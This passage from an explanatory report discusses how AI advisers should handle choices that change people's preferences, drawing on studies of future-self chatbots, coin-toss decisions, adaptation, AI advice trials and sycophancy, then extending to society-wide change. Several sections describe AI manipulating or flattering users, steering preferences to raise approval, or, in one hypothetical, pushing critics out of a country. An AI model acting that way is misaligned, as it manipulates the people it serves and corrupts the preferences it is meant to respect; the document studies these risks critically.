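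Each group had only about 40 people, and the 18.4 per cent is seven people out of 38. The abstract describes the effects of meeting a single future self as significant, but the p-values are 0.068 and 0.054, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for two and three future selves are below it.

The experiment shows that such conversations can change people's choices, but not whether the forecasts were accurate, since nobody has yet lived those 30 years. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every future self to describe a good version of its path, and they tell users to treat the conversations as aids to imagination. A designer who showed Ana only a contented enhanced self would probably make her more likely to accept. Showing her a contented unenhanced self as well would be fairer, but participants who met both future selves changed their minds most often. Those who talked to future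 selves did not gain a significantly greater sense of agency than the control group, or become less conflicted about the decision.

Villiger doubts that talking to a simulated parent would help people know what they would be like as parents. How parenthood changes someone depends partly on the particular child, and he sees no reason to expect more from a simulation than from talking to a real parent who used to be like you. Register and colleagues claim only that a good simulation could improve on statistics, other people's testimony and unaided imagination. Both could be right, since a simulation might give Ana better information than her friends can without giving her what Paul thinks she needs to know.

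### What a perfect forecast would leave open

Even if the AI knew for certain that the enhanced Ana would rate her new life 12, her present self would still rate it 2. Villiger's last argument is that no forecast can determine how much weight present and future preferences should get, because this is a question about what ought to count. Bob's case supports this argument, because what the AI should do remains ambiguous even though Carroll and colleagues assume the AI knows all of Bob's reward functions.

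Knowing more about Bob would improve the AI's predictions, but it would not tell the designer what the AI should aim for. Suppose the designer added Bob's state of mind to the AI's description of the world, so that the AI always knew what he currently wanted. Carroll and colleagues argue that this would not resolve the conflict, because the designer would still have to decide which of Bob's states to use in scoring each step. One option, the real-time objective, leads the AI to convert him.

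The weighing question also affects how good the forecast needs to be. The calculation with p counted only the later self's ratings. If the present Ana's rating of 2 has weight w, the AI needs more confidence before it should accept:

| Weight on Ana's present self | Accept only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 or more | No forecast is good enough |

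If the weight is 0.2 or more, a better forecast doesn't change the decision. So an engineer has to settle the weight before judging whether the AI predicts well enough to act for Ana.

Better understanding would still remove some conflicts. If Ana's 2 comes from fear that she would care less about her sister, good evidence that patients stay close to their families might raise it to 11, and then both selves would favour accepting. Facts wouldn't resolve the conflict this way if she simply didn't want to become a person with sharper thoughts and different loyalties.

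A defender of the hopeful view could also say that understanding Ana includes knowing how she wants such conflicts settled. She may have views about which changes in herself she would welcome, and a perceptive AI could learn them. Carroll and colleagues leave such meta-preferences out of their model, so their result does not rule out this possibility. But some people will have no view about how to settle the conflict.

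### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues compare the lack of a perfect objective to the impossibility results for combining different people's preferences. The best known is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries hold elections anyway, and most voters accept the results. Friends, parents and doctors also help people through life-changing decisions without a theory of whose preferences count, and most of us find much of that help acceptable. An AI that learned from many examples of such help might behave acceptably too.

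This is a good reason not to demand a theory before AI systems give any advice. But people's help is acceptable partly because of the conditions in which they give it. A friend who pushes Ana towards the enhancement has limited influence, other friends may disagree with him, and he usually has to face her afterwards. One AI system may advise millions of people, so a slight bias in its advice would push them all in the same direction. Developers may also have trained it to win people's approval, which is a poor way to teach it when to say something unwelcome. An AI that learned from examples of people helping one another could also learn their mistakes.

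### Recognising the choice and saying so

An AI that cannot resolve the conflict could still notice it and tell Ana. It could say that she would probably be glad of the enhancement afterwards, that her present values count against it, and that its recommendation depends on whether she goes by her present values or her later ones. An AI that forecasts well enough to estimate both rows of Ana's table can check whether any option is best in both. Better understanding could therefore make an AI safer by helping it recognize when to leave the decision to her.

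Villiger makes a similar proposal for Chang's hard choices, which he thinks AI will have trouble recognising from behaviour. If tennis and football are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will go on choosing tennis, and your record will look like that of someone who always preferred it. He suggests programmers could make an AI flag a possible hard choice when the options serve different kinds of value, neither is better overall, and the data fit several explanations equally well. For transformative choices, the AI could check whether the step is irreversible, whether other people report that their priorities changed afterwards, and whether the person has done anything similar before.

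An AI that notices the conflict may not mention it. If it was trained to win approval, it could use its knowledge of both selves to choose the one that is easier to please. Researchers would therefore need to test a system's behaviour as well as its understanding.

Researchers could write pairs of requests that look alike but differ in whether the choice would change what the person wants. In one pair, one person asks about a drug that sharpens attention for an afternoon, and the other asks about Ana's permanent procedure. In another, one person is considering looking after a friend's baby for a week, and the other is considering having a first child. The researchers would record how often the AI pointed out, without prompting, that the choice might change the person's preferences. They would also count needless warnings, because an AI that gave this warning every time would catch every transformative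 choice but be of little use.

The researchers should then repeat each request with the facts in a different order, to see whether the recommendation changes when "you will be glad" comes before "this goes against your values". In another version, they would give the AI permission to book the procedure and see whether it asked Ana first. Philosophers disagree about which choices are transformative, so the test should begin with cases on which most of them agree. To check the hope that better understanding brings safety, the researchers would test a series of models and see whether those that predicted people's preferences more accurately were also more likely to raise the conflict.

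Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured whether conversations with future selves changed people's choices, and the preference-prediction studies that Register and colleagues cite measured how closely a model's answers matched people's own. Neither shows whether an AI that understood people better would know what to do, because an AI could do well on both measures and never tell Ana that her two selves disagree.

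## Whether approval after the change shows that the choice was right

Ana's table is based on the assumption that she will be glad of her choice whichever option she takes. Real people sometimes regret large decisions, so their approval of one might be some evidence that they chose well. Suppose Ana rates her life 6 out of 10 today, accepts the enhancement, and rates her life 8 five years later. The higher rating alone doesn't show whether her life has improved, whether it is no better and she now judges it by a standard that suits it, or whether she is defending a decision she cannot undo.

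Nobody offers Ana's procedure, but researchers have followed people who quit their jobs, emigrated or became disabled. Some of these studies make it easier than others to tell whether people's lives got better or their standards for judging them changed.

### Letting a coin decide

People who leave a job or a marriage differ from people who stay, so comparing how happy the two groups are afterwards reveals little about whether leaving was a good idea. The economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by persuading people to decide at random. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a simulated coin to choose between making a change and leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up with a partner and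 415 about having a child.

Some people did what the coin told them. On decisions that independent raters considered important, people whose coin favoured a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to report making one than people whose coin did not. Only chance separated the two groups, so a clear difference in their later happiness probably comes from the coin. If the coin affected their happiness only through what they did, Levitt could calculate the effect of making a change:

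Effect of changing = (average happiness of those told to change − average happiness of those told not to) ÷ (share who changed among those told to − share who changed among those told not to)

In a 2016 working paper, Levitt estimates that, for important decisions, people who made a change because of a coin toss were 2.15 points happier on a ten-point scale six months later. People whose toss came up for change were only about a quarter of a point happier on average than those whose toss came up against it, and Levitt attributes that difference to the roughly one in nine whose behaviour the coin altered. After two months the estimated gain was 0.55, which he could not distinguish from zero. He concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

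The estimates for single decisions are rougher. For quitting a job, the estimated gain after six months was 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe, and the margin of error was nearly as large. For having a child, both estimates were negative but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. A child conceived after the toss would not normally have been born by the last survey, so these figures cannot measure the effect of being a parent.

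The results also apply only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, and most of Levitt's participants were followers of his popular *Freakonomics* work. Ana strongly prefers to decline, so she is not that undecided.

Levitt used a coin toss to rule out the possibility that happier people were more willing to change, but he did not measure participants' values, so he could not rule out that leaving a job alters what a person counts as a good life. Reports from the friends and relatives whom some participants named are more helpful here, because a friend who has not quit her own job presumably still judges by the standard she had before. Among participants with a friend's report, those who had made a change rated their happiness after six months about 0.64 points higher than those who had not, and their friends' ratings showed the same gap. This is some evidence that the changers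 had not just convinced themselves they were happier, although Levitt notes that they may have misled their friends too. The gap is also only a correlation, because he had too few friends' reports to estimate the effect of the coin toss from them.

Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make it again. Those whom the coin told to change were more likely to answer yes to both. But the answers were only weakly related to how happy people were. Happiness had a correlation of 0.18 with thinking the decision correct and 0.10 with being willing to make it again, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures include minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, so the link may be stronger for important ones. Still, an AI that learned only that Ana would make the same choice again would know very little about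 how happy she was.

In the follow-up surveys, people whose change had gone well were especially likely to respond, so an AI that collects other people's testimony may get too favourable a picture. After six months, among participants whose friends considered them happier than average, 83 per cent of those who had changed answered the survey, against 68 per cent of those who had not. Among the less happy, the figures were 68 and 64 per cent. Harman's advice that Cecile should ask parents about their lives works best if parents who had a bad time are as willing to talk as the others.

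### Seeing the old life differently

Emigration changes people more deeply than most of Levitt's decisions, and New Zealand has in effect run an experiment on it by admitting a limited number of people from Tonga each year by ballot. *Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) compared applicants who won the ballot and moved with applicants who lost. The migrants earned much more and their mental health improved, but their happiness fell.

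After the move, the migrants also rated both their current welfare and their welfare before they left. These ratings implied that they had become better off, but they rated their current welfare no higher than the applicants who had stayed in Tonga rated theirs. The migrants had probably marked down their old lives after seeing New Zealand. An AI that asked only the migrants whether they were better off would have been told of a gain that did not appear in the comparison with the other applicants.

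Stillman and colleagues do not conclude that the move did the migrants no good. If living among richer people raised the migrants' standards, an unchanged rating could hide a real improvement. The ratings alone cannot show whether this happened, but the migrants' incomes rose whatever standard they judged their lives by. For a change like Ana's, researchers would also want some measures that do not depend on her opinion of her life.

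Disability researchers have had the same dispute for longer. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and more than half of those with serious, lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Most outsiders would have expected much lower ratings. The outsiders may be wrong about what these lives are like, or the interviewees may have come to use a different standard.

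Health researchers call the second possibility response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) explain that a patient may use the numbers on a scale differently, care about different things, or come to mean something else by "quality of life". A man who used to run marathons and now uses a wheelchair might rate his week an 8, as he did before his accident. If he is comparing it with his worst weeks in hospital, the 8 may describe a worse week than it used to. If he now cares less about sport and more about his family, his life may really be good for him by his new values. An AI that saw only the two 8s could not tell which had happened.

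Researchers also disagree about how far people adapt. Interviews with people who are already disabled cannot show what they would have said beforehand. Lucas (2007) used large German and British surveys that followed the same people before and after they became disabled. He found that their life satisfaction dropped and recovered little in the following years. Using British data, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the initial drop. These findings count against the idea that people come to approve of whatever happens to them. However, hardly anyone chooses to become disabled, and someone who had chosen a change might have more reason to defend it.

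People who have lived in both conditions should in principle be the best judges, but their judgment may depend on which condition they are in now. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. Current patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than former patients did, and former patients valued it much as the general public did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or they may have remembered accurately but judged by the standards of healthy people again. Ana could face the same problem if she tried the enhancement and decided after it wore off. She would know more than she does now, but she might reach a different verdict than she would have while enhanced.

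In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that we shouldn't discount what disabled people say about their lives only because they have adapted. The same reasoning would let us dismiss what contented members of other groups that face prejudice say about their lives, and few of us would accept that. Likewise, we cannot dismiss Ana's approval simply because it comes from changed values. We would need a separate reason to distrust her new values, such as the way she came to have them.

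### Changes that people see as becoming someone else

Parfit suggested that a person can change so much that, in some sense, an earlier self no longer exists. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) studied which changes make ordinary people think this way by describing changes to someone's mind and asking how far the person would still be the same. Participants thought that losing moral traits, such as honesty or compassion, would alter identity more than losing memories or changing tastes.

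In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols later found the same pattern in real families. They surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or a motor neurone disease. Changes in the patient's moral character best predicted whether relatives felt they no longer knew the person, and memory loss was a much weaker predictor. By that measure, if Ana came to care less about her sister, as she fears, that would be a more serious change than any in how quickly she thinks.

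In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked people to imagine changes in themselves. They thought getting worse would disrupt their identity more than getting better would. A decline also seemed more disruptive to people who had expected to improve than to those who had expected to decline.

None of these researchers measured whether anyone's life went well, so their studies cannot show whether a change was worth making. They do suggest that the enhanced Ana's claim to still be herself would mean little. People tend to see improvements as continuous with who they are, and she would see the procedure as an improvement, but she would be judging it by her new standard. Her present self might call the same change a loss and, partly for that reason, the end of the person she is. An AI that wants to know whether Ana thinks the enhanced person would still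 be her should ask her before the procedure.

### Answers that change when nothing has happened

Before concluding that a choice has changed someone's values, researchers need to know how often people answer the same question differently anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them.

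The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were more consistent when nearly every consideration favoured one patient than when the considerations conflicted. People who took more factors into account were less consistent.

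Keswani and colleagues looked for patterns that might explain the changes. Some participants relied increasingly on the factor they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to each factor. The researchers conclude that people's choices alone cannot show why their preferences changed, so an AI also needs to know their reasons. They think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue.

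Choosing which of two strangers should get a kidney is difficult but does not transform anyone, so the study is useful here as a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. Suppose researchers ask 100 patients a hard question about their values before and after an enhancement, and 30 answer differently the second time. If 18 out of 100 people who had no procedure also change their answers over the same period, the enhancement may account for only about 12 of the 30. Without the comparison group, the researchers would greatly overstate the enhancement's effect on the patients' values.

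An AI that asks Ana only once whether she wants the enhancement faces the same problem. Her choice involves many conflicting considerations, and people in the kidney study were least consistent on choices like that. If her answer on Thursday differs from her answer on Monday, the AI should not assume that she has changed her mind.

### Acting on an AI's advice

In all of these cases, the change came from people's own decisions, chance or illness. When an AI has advised on the choice, researchers must also ask whether the AI helped produce the approval.

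*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The 2,302 participants were representative of the UK population. Most of them talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked with it about their hobbies and interests. The researchers questioned everybody again two to three weeks later.

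Of the people who discussed personal problems, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who discussed hobbies. When the AI had personal details, such as age and questionnaire answers, the share rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. An assistant that has known someone for years would have far more information about them than GPT-4o had in this trial, so its influence may be stronger.

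Conversations with the AI briefly improved well-being, but less for people who discussed a problem than for people who discussed hobbies. After two to three weeks, the improvement had faded and the groups no longer differed. Around 6 to 8 per cent of participants showed a marked worsening of depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. The gap was the same in the control group, which received advice about hobbies. People may feel better after following almost any suggestion, or those who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better anyway. In either case, people's satisfaction with the advice is weak evidence that it was good advice about their problem.

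The stakes made little difference to how readily people followed the advice. The researchers had an AI system rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and more than 60 per cent of people reported following even those with high ratings. However, the researchers describe most of the problems as relatively low-stakes, and they blocked potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them.

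Because the control group talked with the same AI, the trial cannot show how people would have fared without one. Two or three weeks is also too short to learn whether a new job has changed someone, though it is long enough to learn whether she has applied for one. The trial does show that a short conversation can affect what people say they do.

### Approving of the adviser

People may also approve of an adviser because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines chatbots that flatter their users. The 2026 version in *Science* covers 11 models and more than 2,400 participants. People who received flattering advice about a conflict with someone else became less willing to try to repair it. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and said they would be more likely to use it again. One possible reason is that the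 flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

Training an AI on these ratings would encourage it to keep flattering people. The experiments separate satisfaction with the advice from at least one thing a good adviser might protect, the user's relationship with the other person. They do not show that every participant should have apologised, since some may have been in the right. They also measured what people intended to do, so they do not show whether someone who broke off a friendship on flattering advice would, years later, be glad of it, regret it or hardly remember it.

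The trial at the UK AI Security Institute found no clear link between overall flattery and whether people followed the advice, although more detailed analyses linked some kinds of flattery with following it more often. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary flattery at random, so their result is weaker evidence about its effects. Flattery might also make people like an adviser without making them more likely to follow its advice.

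Which answer people prefer also depends on what researchers ask them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people pairs of answers to personal questions, in which one answer gave a verdict and the other left the judgement to the user. People tended to choose the verdict when asked which answer they preferred, but the other answer when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. An AI trained only on the first kind of rating would learn to give Ana a verdict even if she would rather have worked the matter out herself.

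### Regretting how much one has relied on AI

Cheng and colleagues studied how often people ask an AI for such verdicts, which the researchers call using it as an oracle. Asking "what should my fitness goals be?" counts, but asking for ways to choose fitness goals does not. The researchers used an AI system to sort the messages after checking that it mostly agreed with human readers.

Fifty-two Americans agreed to share an analysis of their past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, which covered 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages that asked personal questions, the share that used the AI as an oracle rose steadily. Requests for the AI to make a decision became more common, and requests for help thinking through the options became less common. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role in which they used AI most.

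After seeing a report on their own conversations, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. When the researchers asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for verdicts. One participant wrote that when facing big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." If other people do the same, they may rely on AI most for the choices most likely to change them.

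These answers show regret about a habit. Cheng and colleagues did not ask whether any decision participants made on an AI's advice had turned out badly. Somebody can dislike having asked ChatGPT whether to leave her husband and still be glad that she left, or be comfortable with her use of AI and wish that she had stayed. Participants also answered after reading a report that sorted their messages into asking what to do and asking for help, which may have encouraged some of them to disapprove of their own AI use. The 52 participants were a small sample of regular users who were willing to share their records.

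Even so, the study suggests that people may approve of how they make decisions partly because they do not know how they make them. Ana might likewise be content with a year of her AI's steering until she saw a list of what it had left out.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about. All of them talked with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI asked for verdicts in 20 per cent of their messages, compared with 11 per cent for the others. The AI may have answered in a different style when presented as a person, so the difference may not come only from what people believed. The researchers also examined conversations from a three-week trial with 1,015 participants, in which people asked for verdicts more often when the AI was flattering or argumentative than when it was balanced. The way an AI talks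 can therefore affect how much of a decision people hand over to it, even if it never recommends an option.

### What a decisive study would record

A better study would follow people through an experience that often transforms them, such as emigration or the birth of a first child. Researchers could not ethically decide who has a child, but they could vary the advice people receive. One group might discuss the decision with an AI that says early on "you will probably be glad you did it". A second group might hear the same facts from an AI that begins with "this goes against much of what you now value". A third would decide without an AI. Everything the AI says would have to be true for the person hearing it.

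The researchers would have to ask everyone, including the people who declined, the same questions before the choice, soon after it and several years later. The following records would help them tell the possible explanations apart.

| Record | Before the choice | Afterwards | What the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life now | How she rates it | How she rates her new life and, looking back, her old one | Whether she has marked down the life she left |
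| Invented lives | How she rates short descriptions of several people | How she rates the same descriptions | Whether she now uses the scale differently |
| Her values | What matters most to her and which changes in herself she would welcome | What matters most to her now | Whether she has become someone she was willing to become |
| A friend's view | How the friend rates her life | How the same friend rates it | Whether someone who did not make the change sees an improvement |
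| Facts about her life | Income, health, sleep and time with friends | The same facts | What changed whatever she thinks of it |
| The AI's part | What it told her, in what order, and what it left out | Whether she still approves after reading the record | Whether her approval depended on not knowing |

The invented lives would give the researchers a fixed point of comparison. Suppose that before moving abroad, a woman rates her own life 7 and the life of an invented shopkeeper 6. Five years later she still gives her own life 7 but gives the shopkeeper 4. The description of the shopkeeper has not changed, so she has probably become a harsher judge, and her own life has probably improved even though her rating of it is the same. A rating of 8 for the shopkeeper would instead suggest that her life had got worse. The method works less well if the move has changed what she values, because she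 may then rate the shopkeeper lower for having a life she no longer admires. The questions about her values would help the researchers notice this.

The researchers should ask the earlier questions at least twice, a few weeks apart, so that they do not mistake ordinary variation for a change of values. They should also ask people in advance what they would think if they later came to approve of the change. Later approval counts for more if the person had said "I would be pleased to have grown" than if she had said "I would think that something had gone wrong with me".

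The study would have to be large, because advice alters only some people's decisions. In Levitt's experiment, the coin changed about 11 in 100 important decisions. If an AI's advice had the same effect, and making the change improved a person's life by 2 points out of 10, the groups' average ratings would differ by only 0.22 points. If people's ratings vary as much as they did in Levitt's surveys, researchers would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. They would need more to allow for people who stop answering, and they should try especially hard to reach those people, because the ones whose change went badly may be the least willing to reply.

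Thomas would be glad of his choice whichever way his doctor advised him. If everyone in the study turned out equally glad of their choices, the researchers would have to judge the advice by the other records.

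## Choices that would change the preferences of a whole society

Researchers who study emigration can compare people who left with people who stayed. Researchers would have no such comparison for a change that reached everybody, as might happen if most people had Ana's enhancement, children grew up with AI companions, or machines took over nearly all paid work. An AI that advised a government on such a change would face Ana's problem and several she does not have.

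### People who decline

Suppose Ana declines the enhancement but most of her colleagues accept it. Meetings now move too fast for her, and her employer expects more than she can do. She rated declining 10 when hardly anyone had the enhancement, but she might rate it 3 once nearly everyone does. Similarly, a child whose parents refuse an AI companion still spends the day with classmates who confide in theirs. Someone who loves her job may find that it no longer exists, or that her friends have stopped seeing work as part of who they are.

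This pressure can bring about a change that most people opposed. Suppose 40 of every 100 people want the enhancement and accept at once. The other 60 would prefer nobody had it, but most don't want to fall behind. Twenty will accept once a third of the population has, another 20 once half has, and 10 more once three quarters has. The first 40 acceptances bring in 20 more people, the resulting 60 bring in another 20, and the resulting 80 bring in the last 10. Ninety people end up enhanced, though only 40 wanted this to happen. This could happen even if each of them had an honest AI adviser that correctly told her that accepting had become the better option.

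### People born into the result

The enhanced Ana remembers being unenhanced, but someone who has had an AI companion since the age of two has no earlier values to compare with her current ones. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Public opinion can therefore change a lot even if few people change their minds.

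Sebo and Paul think that groups, including whole societies, hold values in the relevant sense, though they accept that groups may not have conscious mental states as individuals do. A group can endorse a value openly, or act in ways that make sense only if it holds that value. Like a person, it also tends to adopt values that fit what it has already done. Sebo and Paul therefore think that groups can have transformative experiences, and their examples range from a household that takes in a new roommate to a society that opens its borders.

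A society also has less evidence than Ana, who can at least ask other patients. Perhaps no other country has given every child an AI companion. A government could study how television and smartphones changed its citizens, but it would need some reason to think companions would have similar effects. It could run a trial in one town, but a short trial would not show what adults who had grown up with companions are like. A trial long enough to show that would already have changed the children's values, just as a long trial of the enhancement might change Ana's.

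A government could also introduce companions in some regions ten years before others and compare the regions. This would be better than nothing, but people move between regions and watch the same programmes. Countries that refused companions altogether would come closest to an unaffected comparison group, though they too would probably feel the effects through trade and competition.

### From 40 per cent to 90 per cent

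Suppose a country is deciding whether to give every child an AI companion, and 40 per cent of adults are in favour while 60 per cent are against. If the country goes ahead, 90 per cent of people alive a generation later will approve. If it declines, 80 per cent of people alive then will be glad it declined. An AI adviser that knew these figures could answer in line with any of the five views about Ana.

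| View | What the AI recommends | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follow present wishes | Decline | 60 per cent are against |
| Follow later preferences | Go ahead, if it considers only the people who live with the change | 90 per cent of them approve |
| Weigh present and later preferences | Decline if the two generations count equally | Average approval is 70 per cent for declining and 65 for going ahead |
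| Examine how the preferences change | Go ahead only if approval would rise in an acceptable way | The 90 per cent does not show how it came about |
| Leave the choice to the people | Neither | The result depends on how they decide |

An AI that saw only the 40 and the 90 could easily make a mistake. Their average is 65 per cent, which looks like a majority for the change. But declining has the support of 60 per cent now and 80 per cent later, an average of 70. If w is the weight on the present generation, average approval is:

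Going ahead = 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w

Declining = 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w

Going ahead scores higher only if w is below one third, and w may depend on how many generations the AI counts. If every generation has equal weight and opinion stays the same after the first, the two options tie when the AI counts the present generation and two later ones, and going ahead scores higher when it adds a third later one. An AI that looked far enough ahead would therefore overrule the present majority for the sake of people who do not exist yet, much as the real-time objective favours changing Ana over a long enough period. These sums also depend only on how many people approve. If the 10 per cent who disapprove were desperately lonely, their objection might outweigh the mild approval of many others.

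To judge how approval would rise, the AI would have to know who had changed their minds. Suppose that a generation later, half the population is old enough to have been asked the first time, and that supporters and opponents have died or emigrated at the same rate. If the older half's views had not changed, 40 per cent of them would approve, and approval in the whole population could not exceed 70 per cent even if every younger person approved. For approval to reach 90 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the older half would have to approve. Only the older people knew the country before the change, so their reasons matter a good deal. They may approve because they have watched their grandchildren flourish, because the companions have spent thirty years soothing their doubts, or because they have stopped objecting to something they can no longer undo.

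The younger half is harder to judge. Ammann asks whether a person directed the change in her own values, but a small child has no settled values to guide such a change. We can't reject every value that comes from upbringing, since nobody would have any left. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions shape values on purpose, and that many thinkers consider teaching fairness and tolerance part of an institution's job. It is more useful to ask whether people raised with companions could still come to reject them. Their approval would count for more if they knew people who had grown up without companions, and if the country still had the schools and habits it would need to return to life without them.

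Leaving the choice to the people raises a difficulty, because deciding together and deciding separately can give opposite results. In a referendum, the 60 per cent would stop the change. If each family decided for itself, the pressure not to fall behind could lead 90 per cent to accept. An AI that takes no side on companions still works within one of these procedures. A vote seems fairer here because each family's decision affects the others, though it binds the 40 per cent who wanted companions for their own children. In either case, an AI adviser should tell people about the pressure before the first families sign up, while they can still act on it.

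The ParetoUD objective lets an AI act only if no possible self would be worse off. It would therefore forbid the change if even one citizen objected, and it would probably forbid most new laws too.

### Technology that changes its users

Companies already offer products that may change what large numbers of people want. Paul discussed them with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology in an episode of the center's podcast, *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021). The episode notes compare joining a social media platform to accepting the vampire's bite. When deciding whether to join, should we go by the preferences we have now or by those we will have as users, when we may want attention much more?

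The notes treat changing a whole society's preferences as more serious than persuasion or nudging. Designers often defend a product by saying that people choose to use it, but this assumes that people formed that preference on their own, when the product may have created it. As with the vampire's bite, it is hard to give informed consent to such a change. It is harder still for a whole society, because people who never sign up and those born later have not consented.

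Two ideas in the notes might help with such choices. The first is to choose whatever path allows an "infinite game" to continue, the writer James Carse's term for a game people play in order to keep playing. This is a reason to avoid changes that would prevent a society from changing again. But a society could go on for centuries in a way that most of us would find horrible, so continuing is not enough. The second, which the notes credit to Daniel Schmachtenberger, is to prefer choices that take more "balance sheets" into account, presumably the gains and losses of everyone affected. The government in the example would then have to consider classmates without companions as well as the families that want them. It would still have to decide how much each group counts, and whether to judge the children's gains by their parents' values or by the ones the companions will give them.

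### Extending the model to a population

Carroll and colleagues wrote their model of changing preferences with one person in mind. They compare combining that person's preferences over time with combining different people's preferences, and add that the first problem is further complicated because the AI can influence the preferences it is meant to serve. Both problems arise at once in a society. The model can be extended to a society if its cognitive state describes what everyone in the population wants, but it would need several additions.

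An assessment of such a choice would need to include people's effects on one another. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers placed simple automated agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged only certain pairs to cooperate, but this changed who interacted with whom and raised cooperation across the whole network. AI companions might similarly change the preferences of children who have never spoken to one.

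The model would also have to allow for births, deaths and emigration, which could create a new influence incentive. An AI rewarded for high average approval could increase its score by making its critics' lives so unpleasant that they left the country. It could also do so by raising children to be easily pleased, which would not require overcoming any earlier preferences.

Finally, someone would have to choose a rule for combining reward functions across people and over time. Even keeping track of them would be difficult. If each of 100 people could have either of two reward functions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than a million trillion trillion. The AI could record only how many people have each reward function, which leaves 101 possibilities. But the record would no longer show who was in the minority, or whether the same people were always in it.

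### The long reflection

Sebo and Paul contrast a cautious society, which limits itself to futures it can already imagine and endorse, with an adventurous one, which may pursue goals its members cannot imagine, let alone endorse. The cautious society may miss much better futures. Sebo and Paul do not choose between the two, and they allow that the right approach for an individual or a small group may be wrong for a large one. When one person takes a risk with her own life, other people who have not changed can still see how it went.

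Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", a limited period in which humanity would act cautiously while it works out what it should want. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes it as a period for working out how best to realise humanity's long-term potential. The idea's best-known advocates, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, would have humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, and then put off ambitious and irreversible projects, such as settling other galaxies, until it has thought carefully about what is valuable. Ord has suggested that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

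MacAskill bases his case for a long reflection on how badly wrong earlier people were. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes him as observing that Aristotle was very intelligent and morally committed but still defended slavery, and that we probably make mistakes of the same kind. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters. If humanity survives for a billion years, that would be 0.001 per cent of its history. Galaxies move permanently beyond our reach every year we delay, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the share we lose each year is small.

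If the country considering AI companions took time to reflect, it might eventually reach a judgement that both the 60 per cent who object and their contented descendants could accept, and then nobody would have to decide which generation's preferences count.

Stocker doubts that humanity could reach such a period of reflection without first making the decisions it is supposed to consider then. For example, ending the threat of nuclear war might require a world government. MacAskill also hopes that the people reflecting might be intellectually enhanced, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions they would have to settle. If they were like the enhanced Ana, they would be inclined to approve of enhancement.

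Stocker points out that a wait of 10,000 years would span about 500 generations, many of which would give up new technologies for the sake of distant descendants. Ord's answer about galaxies does not help someone who dies of a disease that a delayed technology would have cured. People would also be tempted to break the agreement, because the first group to leave for the stars might gain an enormous advantage. The more likely it is that someone will leave early, the less anyone else gains by waiting. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent early departures.

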